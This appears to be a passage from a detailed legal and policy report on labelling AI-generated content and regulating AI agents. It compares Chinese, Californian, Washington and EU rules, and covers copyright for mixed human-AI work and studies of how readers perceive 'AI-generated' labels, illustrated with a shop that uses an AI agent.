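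The weakest category, "suspected", matters most for people whose work a platform misjudges. In Huanqiu's *@内容创作者 明起AI生成内容必须“亮明身份”*, a Chinese news report published the day before the rules took effect, the Renmin University legal scholar Zhang Jiyu argued that an algorithm's guess can support only a "suspected" notice. She wanted easier ways to complain in such cases, and no serious punishment. Work that a person and an agent wrote together is even harder to sort, because the three categories reflect the platform's certainty rather than AI's share of the work.

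### The 2026 Opinions on agents

The labelling Measures don't mention agents. The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology addressed them separately on 8 May 2026, in the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the Opinions' definition of agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The definition doesn't list producing content among these capabilities.

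The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) explains that agents have considerable autonomy and extensive permissions, which bring risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The government also wants agents to be widely used, and is aiming for more than 70% adoption of new-generation smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027.

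Several items bear directly on the question of who authorised an act:

- **Identity and registration.** The authorities are to explore registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities, let people search for agents and list what each one can do. The platforms would also hold information about developers, deployment methods, interface protocols and compliance certificates. How such identities work technically is a separate matter.
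- **Final decision.** The authorities are to separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that an agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and to make the final decision on them, and the agent must stay within its authorisation.
- **Traceability.** The authorities are to explore blockchain and related technologies to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in key applications.
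- **Risk tiers.** In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where agents may operate and could use filing requirements, tests and product recalls. Everyday entertainment and office work would rely mostly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

For the shop, the 200-euro limit looks like an authorisation in this sense. The 85-euro refund is within the limit, but the shop would still have a right to know about it and to make the final decision. It is unclear how this would work in practice. Approving every refund in advance would remove much of the benefit of using the agent, while a right to object afterwards is of little use if the money has already gone.

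The Opinions are best read as policy guidance that doesn't bind companies directly. The official notice, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls them guidelines and gives no start date or penalties. Many of their provisions ask the authorities to "explore", "study" or "encourage" something, which a company can't breach. The date sometimes given for their enforcement, 15 July 2026, appears to belong to China's separate measures on human-like AI services. A vendor still has good reason to follow the Opinions, because they call for mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

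They also offer some help with interpreting Article 3. When Chinese regulators addressed agents that act, they wrote about permission, identity and traceability. This makes it less likely that they regard a payment as synthetic content that needs a label, though it doesn't settle what "other information" meant in 2025.

### Enforcement and compliance

The labelling Measures set no fines of their own. Article 13 leaves violations to the relevant authorities to handle under other laws and regulations so, unlike in the EU, a provider can't find the maximum penalty in the text. In February 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reported that experts still wanted clearer penalties.

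That month the CAC ordered platforms to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 pieces of content over missing AI labels. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) calls this the first major enforcement action disclosed under the rules. A Hong Kong China News Agency headline, listed beside the agency's article *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (香港中通社, 2026), gives the number of accounts as 13,421 and describes the target as *false* information without AI labels. A missing label seems to attract much more attention when the content also deceives people.

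In April, regulators acted against the providers of three platforms for violating the rules on labelling AI-generated content. The measures included regulatory inquiries, orders to correct their practices and warnings, and the authorities also penalised the individuals responsible (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026). The platforms were the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the website of Jimeng AI (Dreamina's Chinese name), according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). The CAC published further cases on 15 September, and *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) highlights one on AI labelling and another on companies that resell access to large models through APIs.

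The largest figures come from a broader campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2026. In its first phase, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. The Hong Kong agency and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) report that by 2 September, in the second phase, the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These totals include impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors, so they don't show how many labelling violations there were.

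In the first four months, major AI services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, while leading social platforms put notices on more than 220 million. That is roughly 680 items labelled by the services for each one labelled by the platforms. Much AI output never reaches a social platform, so this ratio doesn't measure failure. Neither count includes content that should have been labelled but wasn't, so the figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate.

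Qian's observations suggest that the gap is considerable. In early June 2026, after repeated campaigns, she still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and the social platform Rednote. Screenshots, format conversion and editing software can strip the metadata, and Xinhua's reporters found label-removal tools on sale from 9.9 yuan (about US$1.40). Once the metadata is gone, platforms depend on classifiers and human reviewers. Commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-generated images fell to 55% when AI had altered only part of an authentic picture. Human work is also commonly mistaken for AI output, and some digital artists now livestream their work to prove they made it themselves.

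Rednote goes further than the labelling rules require. Between January and April 2026 it handled more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct. Most of them, over 800,000, involved accounts run by AI, and nearly 150,000 involved fabricated posts. Correctly labelling each post might not have satisfied Rednote, because it regards automated interaction as against the purpose of its community. If the shop let its agent run a Rednote account, the platform's own rules could be a bigger obstacle than the Measures.

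## Deciding whether an output must be labelled in US states

In California, the shop's agent can write code, send emails and place orders without labelling them, because the state's labelling duty covers only images, video and audio. The duty comes from the California AI Transparency Act, which the Legislature passed in 2024 as Senate Bill (SB) 942. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and device makers. On 30 September 2026, SB 1000 rewrote much of the Act with immediate effect, so guides from before October describe a user threshold and a visible label that no longer exist.

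### Who has to comply

The enacted text of SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026) defines a covered provider as a person that "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. SB 1000 removed the requirement that the system have more than a million monthly visitors or users, so a start-up with 500 customers now has the same duties as the largest AI companies.

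The Act defines a generative AI system as one that can generate synthetic content "including text, images, video, and audio". The maker of an agent that only writes text is therefore a covered provider, even though the disclosure duty doesn't apply to anything the agent writes. Read literally, the Act also requires that company to offer a free tool for checking pictures and recordings its agent can't make. A court probably wouldn't require this, but the wording matters more now that the threshold no longer protects small companies.

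The shop in the running example buys its agent, so it doesn't produce the system and isn't a covered provider. It also wouldn't be covered if it built an agent only for its own staff, because the public couldn't use the agent.

TechNet, a technology industry group, wanted an exemption for business customers, arguing that a provider doesn't know or control what they generate, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1000, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The Legislature didn't add that exemption. The Act exempts only services that exclusively provide video games not made by users and, until 1 January 2029, systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities.

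### What the provider has to embed

The provider must put a latent disclosure, California's term for a machine-readable mark, into any image, video or audio that its system creates or alters, to the extent technically feasible. The disclosure must give the following information, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page:

- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
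- the time and date of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it
- from 2029, whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology

As in China, none of these fields identifies the principal. The disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and work with widely recognised industry standards. Ordinary metadata is easy to remove, but TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points to a possible solution in the C2PA standard, which can combine metadata with an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. If someone strips the metadata, software can use either one to find a copy of the record stored elsewhere. A provider that relies on metadata alone would have to argue that nothing more durable was feasible.

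Providers must also offer a free verification tool that accepts an uploaded file or a link. The tool only needs to recognise the provider's own output. A provider can send users to another company's tool if that tool meets the same requirements and can read the provider's disclosures.

The original Act also required providers to offer users the option of adding a visible label, called a manifest disclosure. SB 1000 removed this requirement less than two months after it took effect. The bill's author argued that visible labels imply that everything unlabelled is authentic and everything labelled is suspect, whether or not either is true. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to see where content came from. Visible labels can give the false impression the bill's author described, but an optional label did little to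 cause it. Without that option, people may be unable to tell from an AI-generated picture itself that AI made it.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a provider that omits the disclosure for 30 days risks at least $150,000. Only the state Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for this penalty. A provider that falsely presents its system as assistive technology risks $50,000 a day.

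### The agent's pictures and telephone calls

Suppose the shop asks its agent for a picture of a mug for the website. If the agent generates the picture, its provider must embed the disclosure. If the agent only crops and brightens an employee's photograph, the provider doesn't have to disclose anything, because the Act excludes a list of minor modifications that also covers sharpening, resizing, converting files and removing background noise from audio. Replacing the background of a photograph isn't on the list, so if the agent replaces the warehouse shelf behind the mug with a kitchen, the provider must disclose the alteration.

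If the agent emails the picture to a customer, the image file needs the disclosure but the text of the email doesn't. The duty depends on the medium, so a returns policy that needs no disclosure when typed into an email would need one if the agent generated it as an image.

Charts are harder to classify because an agent often draws one by writing a short program, which ordinary plotting software then runs. The Act covers images "created" by the AI system, so whether it covers the chart depends on whether the plotting software counts as part of that system. A sales chart has little to do with the deepfakes that worried lawmakers, but a cautious provider could mark it anyway with little effort.

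The duty probably also covers an agent's telephone calls. Disability Rights California warned lawmakers in 2026 that the Act would mark the speech of people who talk through AI voice tools. The Legislature responded with the temporary exemption for assistive technology, which it would hardly have needed if the Act didn't cover live speech. An ordinary telephone line may not carry a mark reliably, so the provider could argue that marking a call isn't technically feasible. That argument is weaker for a voice message sent as an audio file.

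The shop isn't a provider, but it may have duties as a licensee. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a provider must tell licensees about their obligations under the Act. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither or sends no report, the provider must report it to the Attorney General. The provider doesn't have to monitor its customers, so it may not learn of a modification unless someone tells it.

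The shop's website software might also strip the disclosure when it compresses the mug picture. This changes the picture but not the AI system, so it doesn't seem to trigger the licensing rules. An early version of AB 853 would have banned tools designed mainly to remove latent disclosures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), but the enacted version has no such ban. China, by contrast, bans anyone from maliciously removing labels.

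### Why California left text out

In January 2024, the stated aim of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) was to help consumers identify AI-generated "images, audio, video, or text". By May, the bill's provisions on the detection tool and the optional visible label covered text, but its provision on the compulsory hidden mark did not.

Industry groups wanted text removed from SB 942. TechNet's *Floor Alert SB 942 (Becker)* (2024) argued that compliance would be impossible because no program could watermark text. This was an overstatement, since researchers had already published statistical watermarking methods that favour certain tokens. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more careful in June 2024. Its analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), said that embedding disclosures in text was "not yet feasible at scale". It also quoted a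 privacy group's complaint that a leading detector had identified parts of the US Constitution as probably AI-generated, and noted that such failures mostly concerned text.

The committee noticed that the bill still applied to "image, video, audio, or other digital content", and that a court could read "other digital content" to include text. The committee suggested clarifying this, and the Legislature replaced the phrase with "content that is any combination thereof", which limits the list to the three named media. In August, TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024) withdrew the industry groups' opposition, saying that the amendments and a later start had eased their concerns about feasibility.

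The technical reason for excluding text is weaker now that the EU's Code of Practice calls for providers to watermark all but very short text. California's lawmakers still excluded text when they rewrote the Act in 2026. In its analysis that year, the committee repeated word for word its 2024 remark that it is "far less clear" how to watermark text than images and video.

The record contains no separate argument about code or payments. Lawmakers knew that AI writes software, since the Senate's 2025 analysis lists code among the things generative AI can produce. But the harms they discussed were deepfake pornography, scams, impersonation and election disinformation. A refund sent to a payment service isn't an image, video or recording on any reading. State laws on bots and electronic contracts may still apply to the agent's emails and orders.

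### Platforms and device makers

From 1 January 2027, California will also require large online platforms to show people the marks that providers embed. The requirement covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms, and stand-alone search engines, if they have more than two million unique monthly users. AB 2713 revised these duties before they began (CalMatters, 2026). A platform must detect provenance data, indicate whether the data identifies content as AI-generated or as captured by a device, and let users inspect it. It must not knowingly strip the data if keeping it is technically feasible. It may ignore data that doesn't follow a widely adopted standard.

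The platform's duty applies to "content" in general, unlike the provider's duty. If the agent's vendor attaches standard signed metadata to a PDF because EU law requires it, a large file-sharing platform in California may have to show that metadata, even though California did not require the vendor to mark the text. This reading follows from the Act's wording, though lawmakers seem to have had pictures and recordings in mind.

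Also from January 2027, websites that offer the source code or model weights of generative AI systems for download must not knowingly offer a system that doesn't embed the disclosures. This rule concerns the AI system's own code, so it doesn't affect a repository that holds the agent's 140 changed lines for the shop, unless those lines are part of such a system.

From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must have new devices embed provenance data by default in what they capture, as far as technically feasible. A photograph of the real mug could then carry evidence that a camera took it. People can look for evidence that a picture is real, so this approach relies less on catching every AI-generated picture.

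### Washington and narrower state laws

In March 2026, Washington adopted a law similar to California's, *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (Washington State Legislature, 2026). It applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users and are open to consumers for personal use, according to Morrison Foerster. A business-only agent may therefore fall outside Washington's law but still be subject to California's. Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) reports that either a visible watermark or embedded data could satisfy the law, and that companies must comply only as far as is "commercially and technically reasonable". This lets a provider argue that compliance is too expensive, whereas California's test mentions only technical feasibility.

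Other laws apply to particular uses of synthetic media. California's AB 2355 requires political committees to disclose AI-generated or substantially altered material in campaign advertisements, and many other states regulate election deepfakes. New York requires disclosure when an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-generated figure that appears to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as a specific real performer.

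| Law | Medium | Trigger | Who must act | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | Image, video, audio | AI created or altered it, beyond minor modification | Maker of a publicly accessible generative AI system | 2 August 2026, rewritten 30 September 2026 |
| Washington HB 1170 | Image, video, audio | AI created or materially altered it | Maker of a consumer system with over a million monthly users | Reported as 1 February 2027 |
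| California AB 2355 | Image, audio or video in campaign advertisements | AI generated or substantially altered it | Political committee | 1 January 2025 |
| New York synthetic performer law | Visual and audiovisual advertisements | The advertisement contains a synthetic performer | Whoever produces or creates the advertisement and knows this | 9 June 2026 |

Washington's start date needs checking against the act itself. The Spokesman-Review gives it as 1 February, but another published summary gives January 2028.

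New York's law applies to advertisers, so it could affect the shop directly. If the agent makes a video of an invented woman drinking from the mug, and the shop shows it to customers in New York, the shop may have to disclose that she is synthetic. The law applies only to those with actual knowledge, and it is unclear whether the shop would have that knowledge if the agent designed and published the video without anyone there reviewing it.

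### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A compulsory label is compelled speech even if it is true, so companies can challenge it in court. In July 2025, California lawmakers advanced bills on content labelling, chatbots and AI training. Industry groups warned of First Amendment violations, and several of the lawmakers who introduced the bills conceded that their measures could face tough challenges in federal court, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

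Courts give states more freedom to require factual notices in commerce. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court let a state require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

California has a good argument that the Transparency Act fits this rule. The provider states facts about its own product, namely which system made a picture and when. The data is hidden, so it doesn't interrupt the picture's message. The Act also protects anonymous speakers to some extent, because the verification tool can't reveal a person's information without their consent. In SB 1000, the Legislature based the law on the need to combat misinformation, fraud and extortion.

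Opponents can reply that the Act covers far more than deception. A provider must mark an obvious cartoon as well as a fake news photograph, and an artist who uses the system can't refuse the mark. Whether AI made a work can also be controversial when people treat the answer as a judgement on the work's worth. This objection is stronger against a visible label than against hidden metadata.

Political speech has much stronger protection, and two of California's election laws have failed in court. AB 2839 prohibited distributing certain deceptively altered election material and allowed parody only with a label. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of it at the request of a man whose parody video used a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. The required label would have filled the whole screen. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label some election deepfakes. Both laws were still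 blocked in June 2026, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee reported no such block on AB 2355, the disclosure law for campaign advertisements.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called pre-emption. In August 2025, the same judge struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Platforms could also cite Section 230 to challenge the duties that begin in January 2027, although those duties require them to display existing data and don't make them judge or remove posts.

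Industry groups prefer a single national standard. TechNet argued in 2024 that California should wait for federal work on watermarking and provenance so companies could use the same methods nationwide. The argument has some merit, since providers already face different thresholds and exceptions in California and Washington. But waiting would have left consumers without either law, and California now reduces the conflict by requiring marks compatible with industry standards.

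Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including those that may compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state rules.

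An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and the states have continued to legislate. Washington approved its law three months after the order, and California extended its law to smaller providers six months after that. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), written while California's governor was considering that year's bills, described a growing tension in US AI governance. California's Legislature has narrowed the Transparency Act in one respect. A lawsuit filed before SB 1000 took effect can't continue if the rewritten Act permits the conduct, so a provider that didn't offer the optional visible label in August or September 2026 no longer has to defend that omission.

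## Judging work that people and AI made together

The share of AI-written words in a text is a poor guide to whether the text needs a mark or a label. Suppose an employee of the shop writes a 350-token safety notice in English and the agent translates it into German. AI wrote every word of the German version, but under the EU Guidelines the provider doesn't have to mark it. If the agent instead leaves the notice in English but deletes "not" from "this mug is not safe for hot drinks", it changes less than 0.3% of the text. The deletion reverses the meaning, so the exceptions for minor edits don't apply.

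The percentage of a work that AI produced can't settle whether the work counts as AI-generated, because the rules use different tests. The EU duty to mark content depends on how far AI changed it, while the EU duty to label published text depends largely on whether a competent person checked it. Copyright depends on who made the creative choices.

### How much the AI changed

Under paragraph 59 of the European Commission's Guidelines, the marking duty in Article 50(2) can apply to content that people and AI made together. The Commission treats such content as synthetic if the AI's part goes beyond standard editing, and it sets no minimum share for that part.

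Two exceptions cover light edits. The first is for AI that assists with standard editing, which the Commission describes in paragraph 90 as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new. Correcting grammar, improving readability and fixing the layout qualify. The second, in paragraph 91, is for AI that doesn't substantially alter the deployer's input or its meaning. Applying it requires comparing the input with the output in each case. A transcript of a recorded conversation would qualify.

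Many agents can both proofread a letter and write one. Under paragraph 92, the provider can leave the proofread letter unmarked but must still mark the new one. The agent's software therefore has to judge at each edit whether the text needs marking. A provider could avoid this by marking everything, but then a detector would flag a person's own letter as AI content even if an agent had only corrected the punctuation.

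It is hardest to separate polishing from rewriting. Under the general test in paragraph 90, an edit goes too far if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its meaning, style *or* intent. The Commission's examples of content that needs a mark include rewriting that changes style, structure *and* meaning. An agent that makes a blunt complaint courteous, but keeps the facts and the demand, has changed the style and perhaps nothing else. The general test suggests marking the new version, though the example, read literally, doesn't cover it. The general test is the safer guide, since the examples only illustrate it.

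The 20 July 2026 text of the Commission's Guidelines exempts AI-generated translations of text from marking, but AI-generated summaries of text need a mark. Some accounts of the Guidelines report the treatment of translations differently.

The translation exemption probably doesn't apply if the agent also wrote the original, because the second exception refers to input that the deployer provided. Otherwise a provider could avoid the duty by having its agent draft in English and deliver in German. Translation replaces the tokens that carry a watermark, so a watermark in the English draft would be unlikely to survive, and the provider would have to watermark the German text.

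### Who checked a published text

Article 50(4) requires deployers to visibly label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission regards text as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. Private correspondence, including business correspondence, doesn't count, so an email that an employee reviews and sends to one customer needs no label under this rule.

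Product descriptions usually fall outside the rule too, unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. If the agent writes on the shop's website that a glaze contains no lead, the shop may have a labelling duty. The duty can apply even when AI did only part of the work. One of the Commission's examples is an article about diets and disease in which AI manipulated only some parts.

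The deployer can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and if someone holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

In paragraph 134, the Commission describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people who know the subject and can exercise professional judgement. They must at least check the facts. Editorial control means a responsible editor has the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it.

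A cursory approval therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption, and neither does a spelling check, an automated review or an editorial policy that nobody applies. The exemption replaces the warning that AI wrote the text with a person's judgement, so if nobody exercised any judgement, the reader gets neither. If an agent produces 400 articles a day and one editor approves them all in an eight-hour shift, the editor has 72 seconds for each article, which is hardly enough to read it, let alone check its facts.

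The review also has to come last. Under paragraph 136, if AI modifies, supplements or reformulates the text after editorial sign-off, the deployer must treat the result as AI-generated. For example, if an expert approves a notice and an agent then shortens it for search engines, readers see a version the expert never approved. The Commission removes the exemption only for *substantive* AI changes, so letting AI correct a typing error should be safe. The shop could presumably regain the exemption by having the expert check the new version. An agent with standing permission to update web pages is a particular risk because it can make the shop lose the exemption without anyone noticing. The simplest protection is to lock a page after sign-off.

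Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission expects the deployer to publish the name and contact details of the responsible person, company or office-holder where people can easily find them, for example in a website's terms and conditions.

Deployers that sign the Code of Practice must identify who holds this responsibility and document how they organise reviews, but Freshfields notes that they don't have to record the review of each text. This spares a busy newsroom a lot of paperwork but makes it harder to establish later whether anyone really checked a particular article. A shop that publishes only a few such notices would therefore do well to keep a dated note of each review. Media companies covered by the European Media Freedom Act can rely on their existing editorial procedures and standards, according to Munch (2026) in *European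 Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

The two EU duties can apply differently to translations. The Commission gives a human-reviewed AI translation of an article as an example of text that needs no visible label. This suggests that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest might need one, although the AI provider doesn't have to mark it.

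A watermark without a label is more common than a label without a watermark. Article 50(2) has no exception for human review, so a newspaper's AI-drafted article that an editor has thoroughly checked can lawfully appear without a label but still carry a watermark. Detecting the watermark therefore doesn't show that the newspaper broke the law.

### Altered material in China and California

Neither China's labelling Measures nor California's Transparency Act has an exemption for human review. China's rules describe services that generate or *significantly alter* information content. This wording helps decide which kinds of service need visible labels, but it doesn't provide a test for an individual paragraph. The Measures also set no point at which human rewriting turns AI text back into human text.

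It is unclear whether an employee who rewrites most of a draft may then delete the "AI生成" label from the top. The Measures prohibit *malicious* removal of labels. Someone who has replaced nine-tenths of the words can plausibly deny malice, but not someone who changed one comma as an excuse to delete the label. The cautious course is to keep the label, or to ask the provider for an unlabelled version under Article 9 and take on the labelling duty.

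California's Act doesn't cover text. It judges altered pictures by its list of minor modifications, so replacing the warehouse shelf behind the shop's mug with a kitchen requires a disclosure. The EU result is less certain because the Commission treats deleting a background as a minor edit but requires a mark for replacing objects if that changes the picture's meaning and substance.

### Who made the creative choices

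Copyright law protects a person's original expression, so judging a mixed work means finding the human part. In the United States, the leading court decision is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named his AI system as its sole author. In March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that a work must have a human author. The court pointed out that the Copyright Act bases the length of protection on the author's lifetime and lets authors own property and pass it on, which makes no sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

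People can still claim copyright in work they make with AI under the ruling. Thaler also argued that he himself was the author because he had built and used the system, but he raised this argument too late for the appeals court to consider it. The case therefore offers little guidance on how much a person has to contribute.

The US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025) that users of current, generally available systems don't have enough control over the output through prompts alone to count as its authors. A prompt conveys an idea, and the system determines how that idea is expressed. Repeating or refining the prompt doesn't change this in the Office's view, because the user is still choosing among results the system produced.

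The Office did recognise several kinds of human authorship in AI-assisted work. A person can own their creative changes to an output and their creative selection and arrangement of AI material. If they feed their own writing or drawing into a system, they keep the copyright in whatever parts of it remain perceptible in the output. A writer doesn't lose any protection by using AI as an aid, for instance to correct a text.

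Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* shows how the US Copyright Office treats prompting and editing differently. Allen said he used at least 624 prompts to make the picture in Midjourney, an image generator, before retouching it with other software. The Office was willing to consider his own edits but wanted him to exclude the AI-generated material from his copyright claim. He refused, and in 2023 the Office rejected the application. Allen then sued in federal court in Colorado.

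By contrast, in January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture made by repeatedly choosing areas of an AI image and having the system regenerate them. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the AI-generated parts, not the parts themselves. The difficulty is that choosing regions of one image and choosing among 600 complete images can both take taste and persistence, yet the Office gives much more weight to the first because the maker controls how the elements fit together.

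Chinese courts have been more willing to protect prompted work. In November 2023, in *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing Internet Court found that a man who had made a portrait in Stable Diffusion, another image generator, owned the copyright in it. The court found that he had put intellectual effort into choosing and adjusting the prompts and settings, and that this effort reflected his aesthetic judgement. The defendant, who had used the picture without permission, had to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about US$70).

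Later Chinese claimants have lost because they couldn't document how they made their work. A court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair, partly because she couldn't reproduce them or provide original records of the process. In a case that the Beijing Internet Court publicised in 2025, the claimant offered only a reconstruction produced after the event, which the court didn't accept as proof of creative input. Anyone who wants to claim copyright in an agent's output in China should therefore save the prompts, settings and intermediate versions.

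A text can count as AI-generated for labelling purposes and still contain human expression protected by copyright. The labelling duty applies if AI contributed enough, regardless of how much a person added, and copyright still protects the person's part if it contains enough original expression. In *Li v. Liu*, the court protected a picture that the claimant had posted as an "AI illustration", which it considered adequate disclosure. The European Commission likewise states that labelling a deepfake (a realistic but false AI-made picture or recording) doesn't affect whether it qualifies for copyright.

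Applicants for US copyright registration must disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim.

### One text in four versions

Suppose the shop wants to publish a 350-token notice on its website warning that the glaze on one of its mugs may release lead. The notice would inform the public about consumer safety. California's Act requires nothing for any version of the notice, because it is text. The other rules give different results.

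| How the notice was made | EU machine-readable mark | EU visible label | Chinese labels | US copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes it and AI corrects the grammar | No | No | Probably not | The whole text |
| A person writes it and AI rewrites it | Yes, if the changes affect meaning, style or intent | Yes, unless someone reviews the new version | Yes | The person's wording that survives |
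| AI drafts it and a person rewrites two sentences | Yes | Yes, unless that person also checked the substance | Yes | At most the two sentences |
| AI drafts it and an expert checks the substance | Yes | No, if someone holds editorial responsibility | Yes | Nothing for the checking alone |

The entries for Chinese labels assume that the agent's vendor offers it to the public as a writing service.

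Under the EU's exception for standard editing, the provider doesn't have to mark the corrected notice as AI-generated. Article 50(4) doesn't repeat that exception for deployers, but correcting grammar can hardly count as manipulating a text.

The rewritten notice is riskier than it looks. The employee may know the facts and feel that she has already checked them, but she did so before the AI changed the text. She has to read the new version just as carefully, because the AI may have turned "may release lead" into "releases lead".

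In the version with two rewritten sentences, the employee's purpose matters more than how much she typed. If she only made the opening friendlier, she hasn't reviewed the substance, and the shop must label the notice. If she also checked the product numbers and safety advice against the laboratory report, and was competent to do so, her work could qualify as human review even if she had changed nothing.

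The notice is long enough for the Code's watermark. With 65% of its 350 tokens favoured, the untouched draft has about 228 favoured tokens, compared with 175 expected by chance, and the detector's formula from the first section gives a *z* of about 5.6. Suppose the two rewritten sentences contain 50 tokens, half of them favoured by chance. The total falls to 220 and *z* to 4.8, which is still strong evidence of AI origin. If the employee had rewritten 250 tokens, *z* would be only 1.6, and the detector would probably miss the 100 AI tokens that remained.

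The watermark thus measures how much AI wording survives, not whether anyone checked it. The expert found nothing to change, so her version keeps the full score of 5.6, even though it is the only AI-drafted notice in the table that the shop can clearly publish without a visible label. Her version also has the weakest copyright claim, because confirming that a glaze contains lead takes expertise but adds no original expression.

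### What readers understand by the label

If the shop has to label the notice, it has to decide how to describe the AI's role. The simplest label, "AI-generated", can mislead people about mixed work. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments on the label with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. The label made participants rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third the size of the effect of labelling a headline "false". The researchers traced it to participants' assumption that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision.

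Gilardi and colleagues (2024) asked 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland to rate news articles written by journalists, rewritten by AI or generated entirely by AI. Participants didn't know which kind they were reading and rated all three as equally good. After learning of the AI's role, those who had read either kind of AI article were more willing to continue reading than those who had read the journalists' work. They weren't more willing to read AI-generated news in future, so curiosity may explain the result. Together, the two studies suggest that a label shown beforehand can lower people's opinion of a text even when the text itself is no worse.

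These findings support labels that show the degree of AI involvement. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) argue in *Understanding AI transparency* that a generic label fails even to inform people, because readers take lightly edited human work to be machine-made. In *In Transparency We Trust?*, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) described a spectrum from untouched material through minimal edits and heavy processing to fully synthetic content, and associated the harms mainly with the last two.

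The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025), would have required deployers to classify content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". Miotto and Helberger welcomed this in a written comment on the draft, citing research in which many participants wanted to know whether AI had made all or only part of an image.

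But the "AI-assisted" category was very broad. It included a summary of a human-written text, a replaced face, and noise removal that made an interview seem to take place somewhere else. Readers couldn't have told from the label which of these had happened. Deployers would also have had to classify their own work, and would have been tempted to choose the milder term. An employee who had rewritten two sentences of the shop's notice could have called it "AI-assisted", and few outsiders could have proved her wrong.

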